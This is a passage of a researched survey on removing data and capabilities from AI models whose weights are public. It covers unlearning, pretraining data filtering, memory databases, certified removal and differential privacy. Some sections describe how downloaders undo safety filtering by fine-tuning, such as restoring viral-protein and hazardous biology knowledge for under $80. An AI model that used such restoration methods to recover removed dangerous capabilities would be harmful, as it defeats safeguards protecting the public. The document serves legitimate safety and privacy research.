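That comparison measured outputs, but the weights still hold some knowledge. With the database switched off, the largest model correctly completed 38.5% of the statements in a test of general facts, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 58.1% for the limited-memory model with its database. Some of the 38.5% must be guesswork, since one statement can be completed by guessing that an Indian man named Jaideep Sahni is an actor, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some knowledge remains in the weights. Facts can still enter the weights because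 the program that marks them misses some, and because the loss skips only the value itself. If the next sentence says that the novelist grew up among cut flowers, the model trains on that sentence in the normal way.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined where a correct answer comes from after a fact is deleted. They asked each question three times: with the full database, with the fact and all its aliases deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups disabled. The third condition shows what comes from the weights, and the difference between the second and third shows what comes from other database entries. They tested 12,228 combinations of facts and question styles, using Zhao and colleagues' database and twelve small ones of their own.

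The weights alone gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases. With lookups on, the model rebuilt 0.7% of the deleted answers from the remaining entries in the original database. In the small databases the rate ranged from 3.7% to 13.6%, and was highest where Raeesi and Roed had planted other entries that lead to the same answer. In one example, they deleted the entry that gives Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The database still listed Washington, D.C. as the seat of government of the "Government of United States", and the model found that entry and answered correctly.

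Nothing has leaked by the standard of the retrained reference, as with the inference about Bridgewater's county, because a database that had never contained the first entry would lead to the same answer. Raeesi and Roed conclude that how far a deletion reaches depends on the database's administrator rather than on the model. Their setup also made rebuilding easier than necessary, because the software returned the nearest entry even when none was similar enough to the question. An administrator could turn that off, although a close paraphrase would still get through.

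The 0.11% figure calls for more caution than the 13.6%. It seems to contradict the 38.5% that Zhao and colleagues found with a model of the same size. The two tests used different facts and scoring rules, and Zhao and colleagues accepted an answer anywhere in the first five words. The way lookups were disabled may also explain the gap. In Raeesi and Roed's example, a disabled lookup returned the word "unknown", and the model had been trained to continue from whatever a lookup returns. Someone with the weights can stop the model from making lookups or fine-tune it to answer from memory. Neither study reports such an attack, so the 0.11% describes only the model's output in normal use.

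*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed format with short passages of free text, which the model finds by comparing vectors. Every entry records its source document, so a developer could delete everything that came from one biography. But the new design produces about 240 million entries from the same Wikipedia text, compared with 145 million for the older format, and a version that covers general web pages has 2.2 billion. The same fact will often appear in many entries, under different sources.

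If the developer publishes the database both before and after a deletion, anyone can compare the two versions and read the deleted entries in plain text.

### Stores of learned numbers

Other designs fill the external store with trained vectors or weights, which can hold information that a sentence cannot. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier, MUNKEY, that has a memory entry for every training picture. Each entry has a key, which a separate frozen network computes from the picture, and a token, which is a vector trained to hold what is specific to that picture. To classify a new picture, the model finds the entries with the most similar keys and combines their tokens with information from the new picture itself.

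To delete a training picture, the developer deletes its key and token. This changes no weights and requires neither the picture nor its label. After 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 were deleted, MUNKEY differed from its own retrained reference by an average of 0.56 percentage points across four measures. The best method that changes the weights differed from its retrained reference by an average of 2.71 points.

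However, the main network also trained on every deleted picture, and the design does not stop it from learning details of them. During training, the software sometimes hides the picture and sometimes the token, so that the model cannot rely on either alone. This encourages a division of labour, but Laguna and colleagues write that it is not "a strict formal guarantee". They tested the main network alone with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether a picture was in its training data. The attack did little better than chance. This is good evidence against one kind of leak, but the attack uses only the network's outputs.

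The frozen network that computes the keys could also leak the deleted picture. If the network was trained on that picture, deleting the memory entry does not remove anything the network may have learned from it. Laguna and colleagues also trained a key network on separate pictures, and the method still worked.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a much larger store for language models, designed mainly so that the models could run on phones. A small model, the anchor, is always in use. A bank holds blocks of extra feed-forward weights, one for each group of related documents, and the software adds only the blocks that match the prompt. The groups form a tree, with 16 broad topics at the top and finer divisions below. In one version, the anchor has 410 million weights and uses about 50 million of the bank's 12.7 billion at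 a time.

The researchers tested whether the bank could help with privacy by asking this model for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. It got 70% right, but only 20% when they blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank. They call the result preliminary, and they only masked the weights, which stayed in the bank. A developer could delete the same weights from the released file, which should give the same scores as masking them.

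Such a deletion could remove much more than the atomic numbers and still leave them in the anchor. A sixteenth of the bank is about 800 million weights. If it corresponds to one of the 16 broad topics, it covers some 200 million documents on average. The anchor had already gone through ordinary training on 1.1 trillion tokens before the researchers added the bank, and they then trained it on all the data again together with the bank. It therefore had ample opportunity to learn facts that appear often.

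### What stays in the released file

The designs differ mainly in what the remaining weights and entries have picked up.

| Design | Part removed | State of that part | What can remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | Neurons and attention heads for one subject | Zeroed | What unlabelled text taught the shared weights |
| GRAM | One module per subject | Masked in the tests, absent if the developer removes it | Core weights that text on the subject also changed |
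| REX | New experts | Absent | Knowledge in the old experts and shared weights, which RMU hides |
| Limited-memory models | Database entry | Absent | Related entries, and facts that training put in the weights |
| MUNKEY | Key and token | Absent | A network that trained on the deleted picture |
| Apple's memory bank | Block of weights | Masked | An anchor that trained on all the text |

Only Selective Gradient Masking fully prevents labelled text from directly changing the shared weights. The text can still affect them indirectly, because the shared weights learn from unlabelled text while the reserved weights are active, and so adjust to what the reserved weights contain.

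The methods that isolate material best work on the largest units, such as whole subjects. A developer can reserve weights for biology or cybersecurity by choosing the subject and labelling much of the text before training starts, but can't do this for each person who might later ask for removal. The databases and picture memories can delete a single item on request, but they rely on a network that has trained on the material around that item, or on the item itself.

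Several of these designs also assume that the developer keeps the removed part. GRAM and REX do this deliberately so that approved users, such as vaccine researchers, can get the full model. The removed part is small. A GRAM module in the 800-million-weight model has 49 million weights, and the new experts in REX add about 3% to the experts in Qwen3.5. If that file leaks, anyone with the public model can restore the missing capability without any training. Keeping the removed part is also much better suited to restricting a dangerous skill than to meeting a request for erasure, because a company that stores someone's data in a separate module has not deleted it.

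## Leaving the data out of training

The simplest way to keep a document out of a model's weights is never to train on it. Suppose a developer filters every copy of the invented novelist's biography out of the training data before training. The resulting model is the retrained reference, so it meets the definition of absence with a tolerance of zero. It has no mask that a downloader could remove and no separate module that could leak.

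This holds only for the documents that the filter removed. If the developer wants to leave out a set F and the filter removes a slightly different set F′, the model is the reference for F′. It may have learned the father's occupation from a document that the filter missed. A downloader can also add missing knowledge to a clean file if they can find it elsewhere.

### Filtering a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well a filtered model withstands someone who has the weights. (They first posted the paper in August 2025.) They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without a filter. The target was the biology in the WMDP benchmark, whose questions are a fairly harmless stand-in for truly hazardous information. The filter had up to two stages:

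1. A program searched each document for technical terms that a language model had listed in advance. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material.

The first stage is fast but crude, and can flag ordinary public-health advice. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged. The weaker filter used the classifier only in a short final phase of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

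The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability. They did no better than guessing on the biology questions when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full answers instead of letting them pick a letter. The unfiltered model was not very strong either, because the researchers stopped training it once it got half of the benchmark's biology questions right.

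The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about the unwanted topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted topics. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models, because they had no suppressed knowledge to release.

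A filtered model lacks the facts removed from its training data, but it can still use them if someone supplies them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model answered well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts this way, but every defence they tested failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

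### Putting the data back into protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in such strings, and biologists use it to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Developers typically publish the weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without proteins from viruses in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the entries in the database.

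The effect was selective, and it grew with the size of the model. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a score that is 1 if the two rank the mutations identically. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were as follows:

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
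| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Most of the loss in these averages came from a single family of viruses, and the filter hardly changed the predictions for some others. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. For the largest model, this took 12–20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost $47–79 at a rental price of $4 an hour. At the same rate, a model with 650 million weights cost about $15 to restore and one with 150 million cost about $1. The restored models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral proteins.

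A summary of the study, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of biological models other than language models have any safeguard, including filtering.

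Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning quickly recovered excluded knowledge in some cases, and that simple probes could detect relevant signals in the activations of filtered models. This can happen even if the filter missed nothing, because a model can learn useful patterns from related proteins, and a probe learns from the labelled examples used to train it.

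### Why one filter seemed to hold and the other did not

When *Deep Ignorance* first appeared, a University of Oxford announcement (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Fourteen months later, Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model for less than $80. The two teams ran different tests, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

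O'Brien and colleagues measured how much the attack achieved within a fixed budget, whereas Maiwald and colleagues kept training until the model had caught up. Judging by the amount of computing used, Maiwald's largest model needed about a billion tokens to catch up at filling in hidden amino acids, roughly three times the entire budget in *Deep Ignorance*. It needed perhaps 300 to 400 million to catch up at predicting mutations. The comparison is only rough, because a token in a protein model is a single amino acid.

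The attackers also put back different shares of the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the same sequences that the filter had removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, the stronger filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data, or about 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The attack on the filtered model went through its documents twice, so it put back about 150 million different tokens, less than half a percent of what the filter had removed. Much of the removed text was irrelevant to the test, but some of it probably gave background that would help a model learn from specialist papers.

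The choice of tests may also have mattered. Fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences directly trains it to fill in hidden letters in those sequences, while training a model on scientific papers prepares it less directly for a test of particular facts.

Computing is cheap in both cases. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and take this as the cost of undoing the filter. A full recovery could cost more, because *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance up to that point. But even ten times as much would be only $500, and the paper concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

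They expect the main obstacle to be good training data. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble. This obstacle is much smaller for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing those sequences out of their estimate.

The strictness of the filter also matters, and not every filter provides a tenfold advantage over methods applied after training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tuning easily reverses. Undoing a filter that dropped whole documents took 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing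 RMU, while undoing one that removed individual medical tokens took 13 times as many.

It is unclear how well the protection will hold up in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models took more tokens to restore, while Rathi and Radford found that they took fewer tokens relative to the number used in the original training. The results differ partly because Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so this ratio could fall even if the number of tokens rose. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of training data for every size.

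### Private records and public knowledge

Both the protein sequences and the biology papers exist outside the model, so an attacker can collect them and train on them. An attacker can't do this with a private record they have no copy of. Suppose the only source for the father's occupation is an unpublished letter, which the developer filters out of the training data. However long an attacker fine-tunes the model, they won't recover the answer, "florist", because none of their training text states the father's occupation. Someone who has the letter could train the model on it, but they would already know the answer.

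Leaving data out of training has an advantage over unlearning. Deeb and Roger recovered unlearned facts that were not in their fine-tuning data, but only because those facts were still in the weights. The same attack on a model trained without the data can recover only what the remaining data imply.

A published novel left out of training is easy to add later, since anyone who owns a copy can fine-tune the model on it. But a developer who promised the author that the model would not contain the book has still kept that promise, because the file people download has no copy in it. If a downloader adds the book, the downloader made that copy, not the developer.

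With a dangerous skill, the developer wants to prevent anyone from training a model that has it. Public data is a bigger problem here because a trained model can do things that its training data can't. A database of proteins, for example, does not predict the effects of mutations. Filtering such a skill out of an open-weight model makes it slower and more expensive for an attacker to restore, because they have to find suitable data, prepare it, pay for computing and know how to fine-tune a model. They can skip all of this if a document in the prompt is enough for the task.

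The delay may also get shorter. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) predicts that coding agents will get better at reproducing biological tools from limited public information. Similar agents could help people who don't know how to fine-tune a model.

Restricting access to the data would make public knowledge harder to obtain, as private records are. Maiwald and colleagues see some encouragement for this in their results. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, their model with 650 million weights got worse mainly at those families, so it had not simply worked out the missing patterns from related proteins. An attacker without the restricted data might therefore struggle to restore the ability. Restricting access can only work for data that are not already widely available.

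### What filters miss

If a passage occurs 1,000 times in the training data and a filter catches 99% of the copies, ten copies remain. Whether the model memorises the passage from those ten depends on the model's size and on the text. A single missed copy of a private record can break a promise to leave that record out of training. Keyword searches are especially likely to miss documents that describe something in everyday words.

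Unwanted material can also appear in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages, but it still learned some basic French. Some of the pages contained a stray French sentence, such as a quotation. A filter that sorts whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the page.

Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens. Their strictest version replaced every medical token with a placeholder. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. At a given level of medical knowledge, token filtering also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than document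 filtering did.

Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers made it worse by flipping labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything even slightly suspicious, but the model then gets worse at other subjects too. The classifier also detects text about medicine, so it may miss passages that look unrelated but still make a model better at medicine.

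*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial removal at Anthropic. Researchers used a classifier to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. This reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 40%, this reduction would leave the filtered model at 35%, which is still above chance.

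Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency to be rude doesn't depend on particular facts.

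In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found something similar in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, where a model often learns from example answers written by another model. One unwanted behaviour they studied was confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts did not. The model evidently learned the confusion from other examples too, and the researchers do not know which ones.

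### Facts that the remaining data imply

Even if a filter removes every document that states a fact, a model can still infer that fact from the documents that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no document in the fine-tuning set did so and the prompt contained no distances.

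Skills depend even less on particular documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search through a sample of five million training documents for answers to questions the models had been asked. For a model with seven billion weights, the researchers found full answers to factual questions in 73 documents. For one with 35 billion weights, they found no full answer to any question that required several steps of reasoning. The answers could be elsewhere in the training data, or the models may have learned a general method from many documents that a filter would have no reason to remove.

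As with Bridgewater's county, such inferences do not count as leaks when the retrained reference is the standard. To prevent them, the developer would also have to filter out the clues, many of which may be useful facts about other people and places.

### Requests that arrive after training

A developer has to decide what to filter before training starts, but people often ask for removal only after seeing what a model reveals about them. By then, filtering means training a new model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training did, so nearly all the computing power needed to start again would go to training.

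Developers can collect deletion requests and leave all the requested documents out of the next model. People would then have to wait for that release, and the old model's weights would remain in circulation. If a document entered the training data late, the developer may be able to restart from a checkpoint saved before that point, but this requires knowing when each document was first used in training. Modular designs such as NULLs avoid retraining, but only for sources that the developer separated in advance.

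A developer can also anticipate some requests by filtering out whole categories of data, such as phone numbers and home addresses. These have a recognisable form, and most users would not miss them. It is much harder to predict which ordinary sentences someone will later want removed. A statement that a novelist's father was a florist looks like any other biographical detail, and filtering out all such details would produce a model with very little information about anyone.

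## Which guarantees hold against someone who has the weights

Developers usually can't afford to retrain a large model for every deletion request. Some cheaper methods come with a mathematical guarantee about what remains in the model, while others have only passed tests. The table shows what each kind of assurance covers once people can download the weights.

| Assurance | Covers the weights as well as the answers | Holds if an earlier version is public | Covers many records at once |
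|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Certified removal | Yes | No | Yes, if the proof covers the whole forget set |
| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes, if the earlier version has the same protection | Only a few, because it weakens with every record |
| Attack testing | Only against the attacks that testers tried | Only if the testers had that version | Only the records they tested |

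### Retraining part of a model

Full retraining is exact by definition. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper way to get an exact result, which they call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training:

1. Split the training data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the data one slice at a time, and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
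4. Let the models vote on every answer.
5. To delete a record, go back to the last copy saved before its slice, and retrain that one model from there.

The other models never trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model had too little data. Starting every model from an already trained network reduced the accuracy drop to about two points, but the guarantee then does not cover that network's training data.

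SISA would suit a language model badly. Users would have to run 20 models instead of one, and each would have learned from a twentieth of the text. Repeated text also spoils the saving. If k copies of a passage fall at random into S shards, the number of models to retrain is on average

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards and 20 copies, that is about 13 of the 20 models.

Deletion can be exact and take little computation if a formula determines the weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from filters that they designed by hand before using any data, plus a final layer that depends on the training pictures only through certain sums. To delete a picture, they subtract its share from the sums and recalculate the layer. The result matched full retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests they tried. But these classifiers got only 49% of the CIFAR-10 pictures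 right. Replacing the filters with a large pretrained network raised this to 98%, but the guarantee again did not cover that network's own training data.

As with the salary averages, exactness does not protect the deleted data from someone who has both versions. Comparing the old and new classifiers revealed most of the deleted pictures. The researchers also point out that some exact methods fail when people study a published model before choosing what to delete, because the model can reveal random choices that the method will reuse.

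### The certified removal inequality

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined a standard that allows a small difference from retraining. Let U be the file a developer publishes after removing the data, and let R be a file produced without the data. Both depend on chance, because training does. Removal is certified with parameters ε and δ if, for every set T of possible files,

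Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ T] + δ

The file is almost equally likely to have any given property whether the developer removed the data or never used them. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. With ε = 0.1, neither can be more than about 1.105 times the other, apart from δ.

The second parameter, δ, allows deletion to fail completely some of the time. Suppose a developer retrains properly after 99 out of 100 deletion requests, chosen at random, and republishes the original model after the other one. This satisfies both inequalities with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, so δ must be far smaller than 0.01 for the guarantee to offer much protection.

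The guarantee covers anything a downloader might do to the file. Suppose someone fine-tunes it for a week, reads its activations, and then guesses what the invented novelist's father did for a living. Let T be the set of all files for which this procedure ends in the guess "florist". The inequality holds for every set of files, so it holds for T. If the procedure guesses right 20% of the time when it starts from R, and ε is 0.1, it can guess right at most about 22.1% of the time when it starts from U. The bound also covers attacks that make random choices, because it holds for each choice and therefore on average. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the bound survives any processing of the model.

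Certified removal therefore meets the definition of absence, with a tolerance τ of about two percentage points in the example.

The argument fails if an earlier version of the model is public, because that version depends on the forget set. The argument covers an attacker who starts with only U and knowledge that does not depend on the forget set.

New weights that are close to the retrained ones can still reveal that a deleted record was used in training. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If a removal method reduces that weight from 0.8 to 0.0001, the model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who reads the file can tell that the record was there. Certified methods therefore add random noise, so that a value of 0.0001 would be about as likely without the record.

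### Which models have such proofs

Guo and colleagues proved their main result for linear models, such as those that predict a yes or no from a weighted sum of facts about a person. Before training, the developer adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises. To remove a record later, the developer makes one correction to the weights w:

w_new = w + H⁻¹ · Δ

Here Δ measures the record's pull on the weights, and H measures how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves. The corrected weights usually differ slightly from the retrained weights, and the noise from the random term hides the difference. The possible difference grows in proportion to the number of removals, so the original noise is eventually not enough to hide it.

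This works because the loss of such a model has a single lowest point, which the correction can aim for. Neural networks have many low points. Earlier proofs for them assumed that the loss was smooth, and often that the developer knew exactly how smooth. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoided such assumptions with a method called noisy fine-tuning:

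1. Shrink the trained weights until their overall length, as a vector, is at most C₀.
2. Take a training step on the retain set, with a limit on how far the gradient can move the weights.
3. Add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps a fixed number of times.

After the first step, the weights of the original model and those of a retrained one are at most 2C₀ apart. The noise gradually obscures this difference, and nothing can restore it because no later step uses the forget set.

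The simplest certified method adds all the noise at once. Under the standard formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to each weight has a typical size of almost ten times C₀, the maximum length of the whole set of weights, which would make the model useless. Spreading the noise over many steps lets training repair some of the damage.

Even so, noisy fine-tuning can severely reduce a model's accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to a small image classifier that classified 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell below 20% and did not recover in 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to the number of weights. If the noise on each of d weights has a typical size of σ, its overall length is about σ · √d, while the limit on each training step does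 not grow with d. For a model with a billion weights, √d is about 32,000.

The certificate does not rule out such a collapse, because R in this method is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, so both models can be equally bad. Even replacing every weight with a random number would satisfy the definition perfectly.

Dolgova and Stich also argue that a method like this cannot be fast and still produce a good model. The proof covers any starting point, including a network with random weights. If a few noisy steps turned the trained model into a good certified model, the same steps would have to turn a random network into one almost as good, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. A developer who wants a good model would therefore need about as long as retraining takes.

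Their own version works on one block of weights at a time and replaces the worst-case distance 2C₀ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. It lost much less accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. But the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, and measuring the distance directly would require retraining, which the developer wanted to avoid.

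No useful large language model yet comes with a proof of this kind. Dolgova and Stich describe certified methods as hard to scale to very large models, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues treats applying them to such models as an unsolved problem. The methods developers use on language models have no certificate, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found none among those it reviewed that matches retraining without the forget set.

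A certified model can also respond differently from a retrained one to individual pictures. Hsu and colleagues showed this by altering deleted pictures too slightly for a person to notice. In some cases the certified model recognised the altered picture and the retrained one did not. This is consistent with the inequality, which limits how likely each outcome is over all possible runs of the procedure. Two models retrained from different random starting weights would also disagree about some pictures.

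### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. A training procedure has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set T of possible files,

Pr[Train(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Train(D′) ∈ T] + δ

Differential privacy uses the same inequality as certified removal, so its guarantee also holds when someone inspects or fine-tunes the weights. But it compares training with a record to training without it, and involves no removal step.

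Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that someone's letter was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring δ, anything the attacker learns from the file can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds can rise to about 2.7 to 99, a probability of 2.7%. The bound is less reassuring when the attacker already had good reason to suspect the letter was in the data. With ε = 2, a 50% suspicion could rise to 88%.

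Guo and colleagues conclude that a developer who has trained a model with differential privacy can answer a request to remove one record by doing nothing, because the model already meets the standard for certified removal. Bourtoule and colleagues disagree, arguing that forgetting means reducing a record's contribution to zero. Differential privacy only keeps each contribution small, and it cannot reduce them all to zero because the model would then learn nothing. The two groups agree about the mathematics but not about what counts as forgetting. A small ε may be enough for someone who wants protection from attackers, but a developer who relies on it would be wrong to say that the model no longer uses a person's letter.

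Unlike the other guarantees, differential privacy also protects the record in versions that people have already downloaded. If a developer trains two models on the same letter with ε = 1 each, the combined bound against someone who has both files is ε = 2. If the developer retrains the second model without the letter, only the first depends on it, and the bound stays at ε = 1.

The protection weakens quickly when a person appears in several records, because the factor for k records is e^(k·ε). The table shows the effect for ε = 2, again ignoring δ.

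| Records | Largest factor | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 80% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 99.99% |
| 50 | e^100, or about 10^43 | Practically 100% |

For an author with 50 records in the training data, the bound is too weak to guarantee anything, though the model may not reveal the author's work.

A developer can avoid the problem by treating everything from one person as a single record. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) warns that this unit must be chosen carefully and that protecting whole users may be necessary. However, it is hard to know who wrote what in web text, and grouping by author does not protect the people the text describes. If 50 journalists mention that the novelist's father was a florist, the fact appears in 50 separate records.

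### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with a billion weights. Google Research's announcement calls it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team trained the model on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier model, Gemma 2. At each of 100,000 training steps, the software calculated the change that each of about 518,000 texts would make to the weights, limited the size of each change, added the changes together, and added noise to the total. Such large batches are necessary to make the noise smaller relative to the total.

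The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each document. The software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across many. A private letter has the full protection if it lies entirely within one sequence, but if it straddles two, the second row of the table applies.

Repeated text has less protection because the guarantee counts each repetition separately. The team drew some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. A novel of 130,000 tokens fills about 127 sequences even if it appears only once, so the guarantee for the whole novel is meaningless, although each page still has its own guarantee.

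The team also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and comparing its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced a passage, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested reproduced some. This result is stronger than what the proof guarantees for repeated passages, but the test used only prompts.

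The loss of quality is large, as these scores show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 is an ordinary model of the same size as VaultGemma, but it has a newer design, so privacy does not explain the whole gap between them. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The biggest relative loss is in general knowledge, which makes sense because training that limits what a model can learn from any one text also limits its knowledge of facts that few texts mention.

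Google later also applied differential privacy to fine-tuning. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a talk given in June, presented a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own documents while protecting those documents from extraction. This is much cheaper than private training from scratch, but it does not protect the text in the original training data. The VaultGemma team had warned that calling a model fine-tuned this way "private" can create a false sense of security.

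### Why the training history matters

Most unlearning methods for language models have no proven guarantee. Those that use only the forget set, including the basic forms of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, cannot reliably match the retrained reference even in principle. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that the outcome of these methods depends on the order in which the model learned its training data.

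The proof concerns linear models trained on two datasets, A and B. One model is trained on A first and the other on B first, so their weights differ slightly. Gradient ascent on the forget set then multiplies part of this difference at every step. If the models start 0.01 apart in some direction and each step increases the gap by 10%, they are about 1.2 apart after 50 steps. Their predictions also move apart, so after enough steps, a method that ignores training order can bring at most one of them close to a given retrained model.

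Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one of them, a set of polite refusals. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders. Models usually unlearned the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama, for instance, the log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when they were learned first and by 2.9 when they were learned last.

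The result does not apply to methods that also use the retain set, to certified methods, or to models that a developer prepared for deletion during training. It matters most for a company that has built a product on someone else's open-weight model and then receives a deletion request. Such a company often lacks both the training data and a record of the order in which the developer used it.

### Why the file cannot prove the deletion

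Suppose a developer says it retrained a published model without the novelist's biography. An outsider cannot confirm this by checking that training on the remaining data could have produced the weights, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021).

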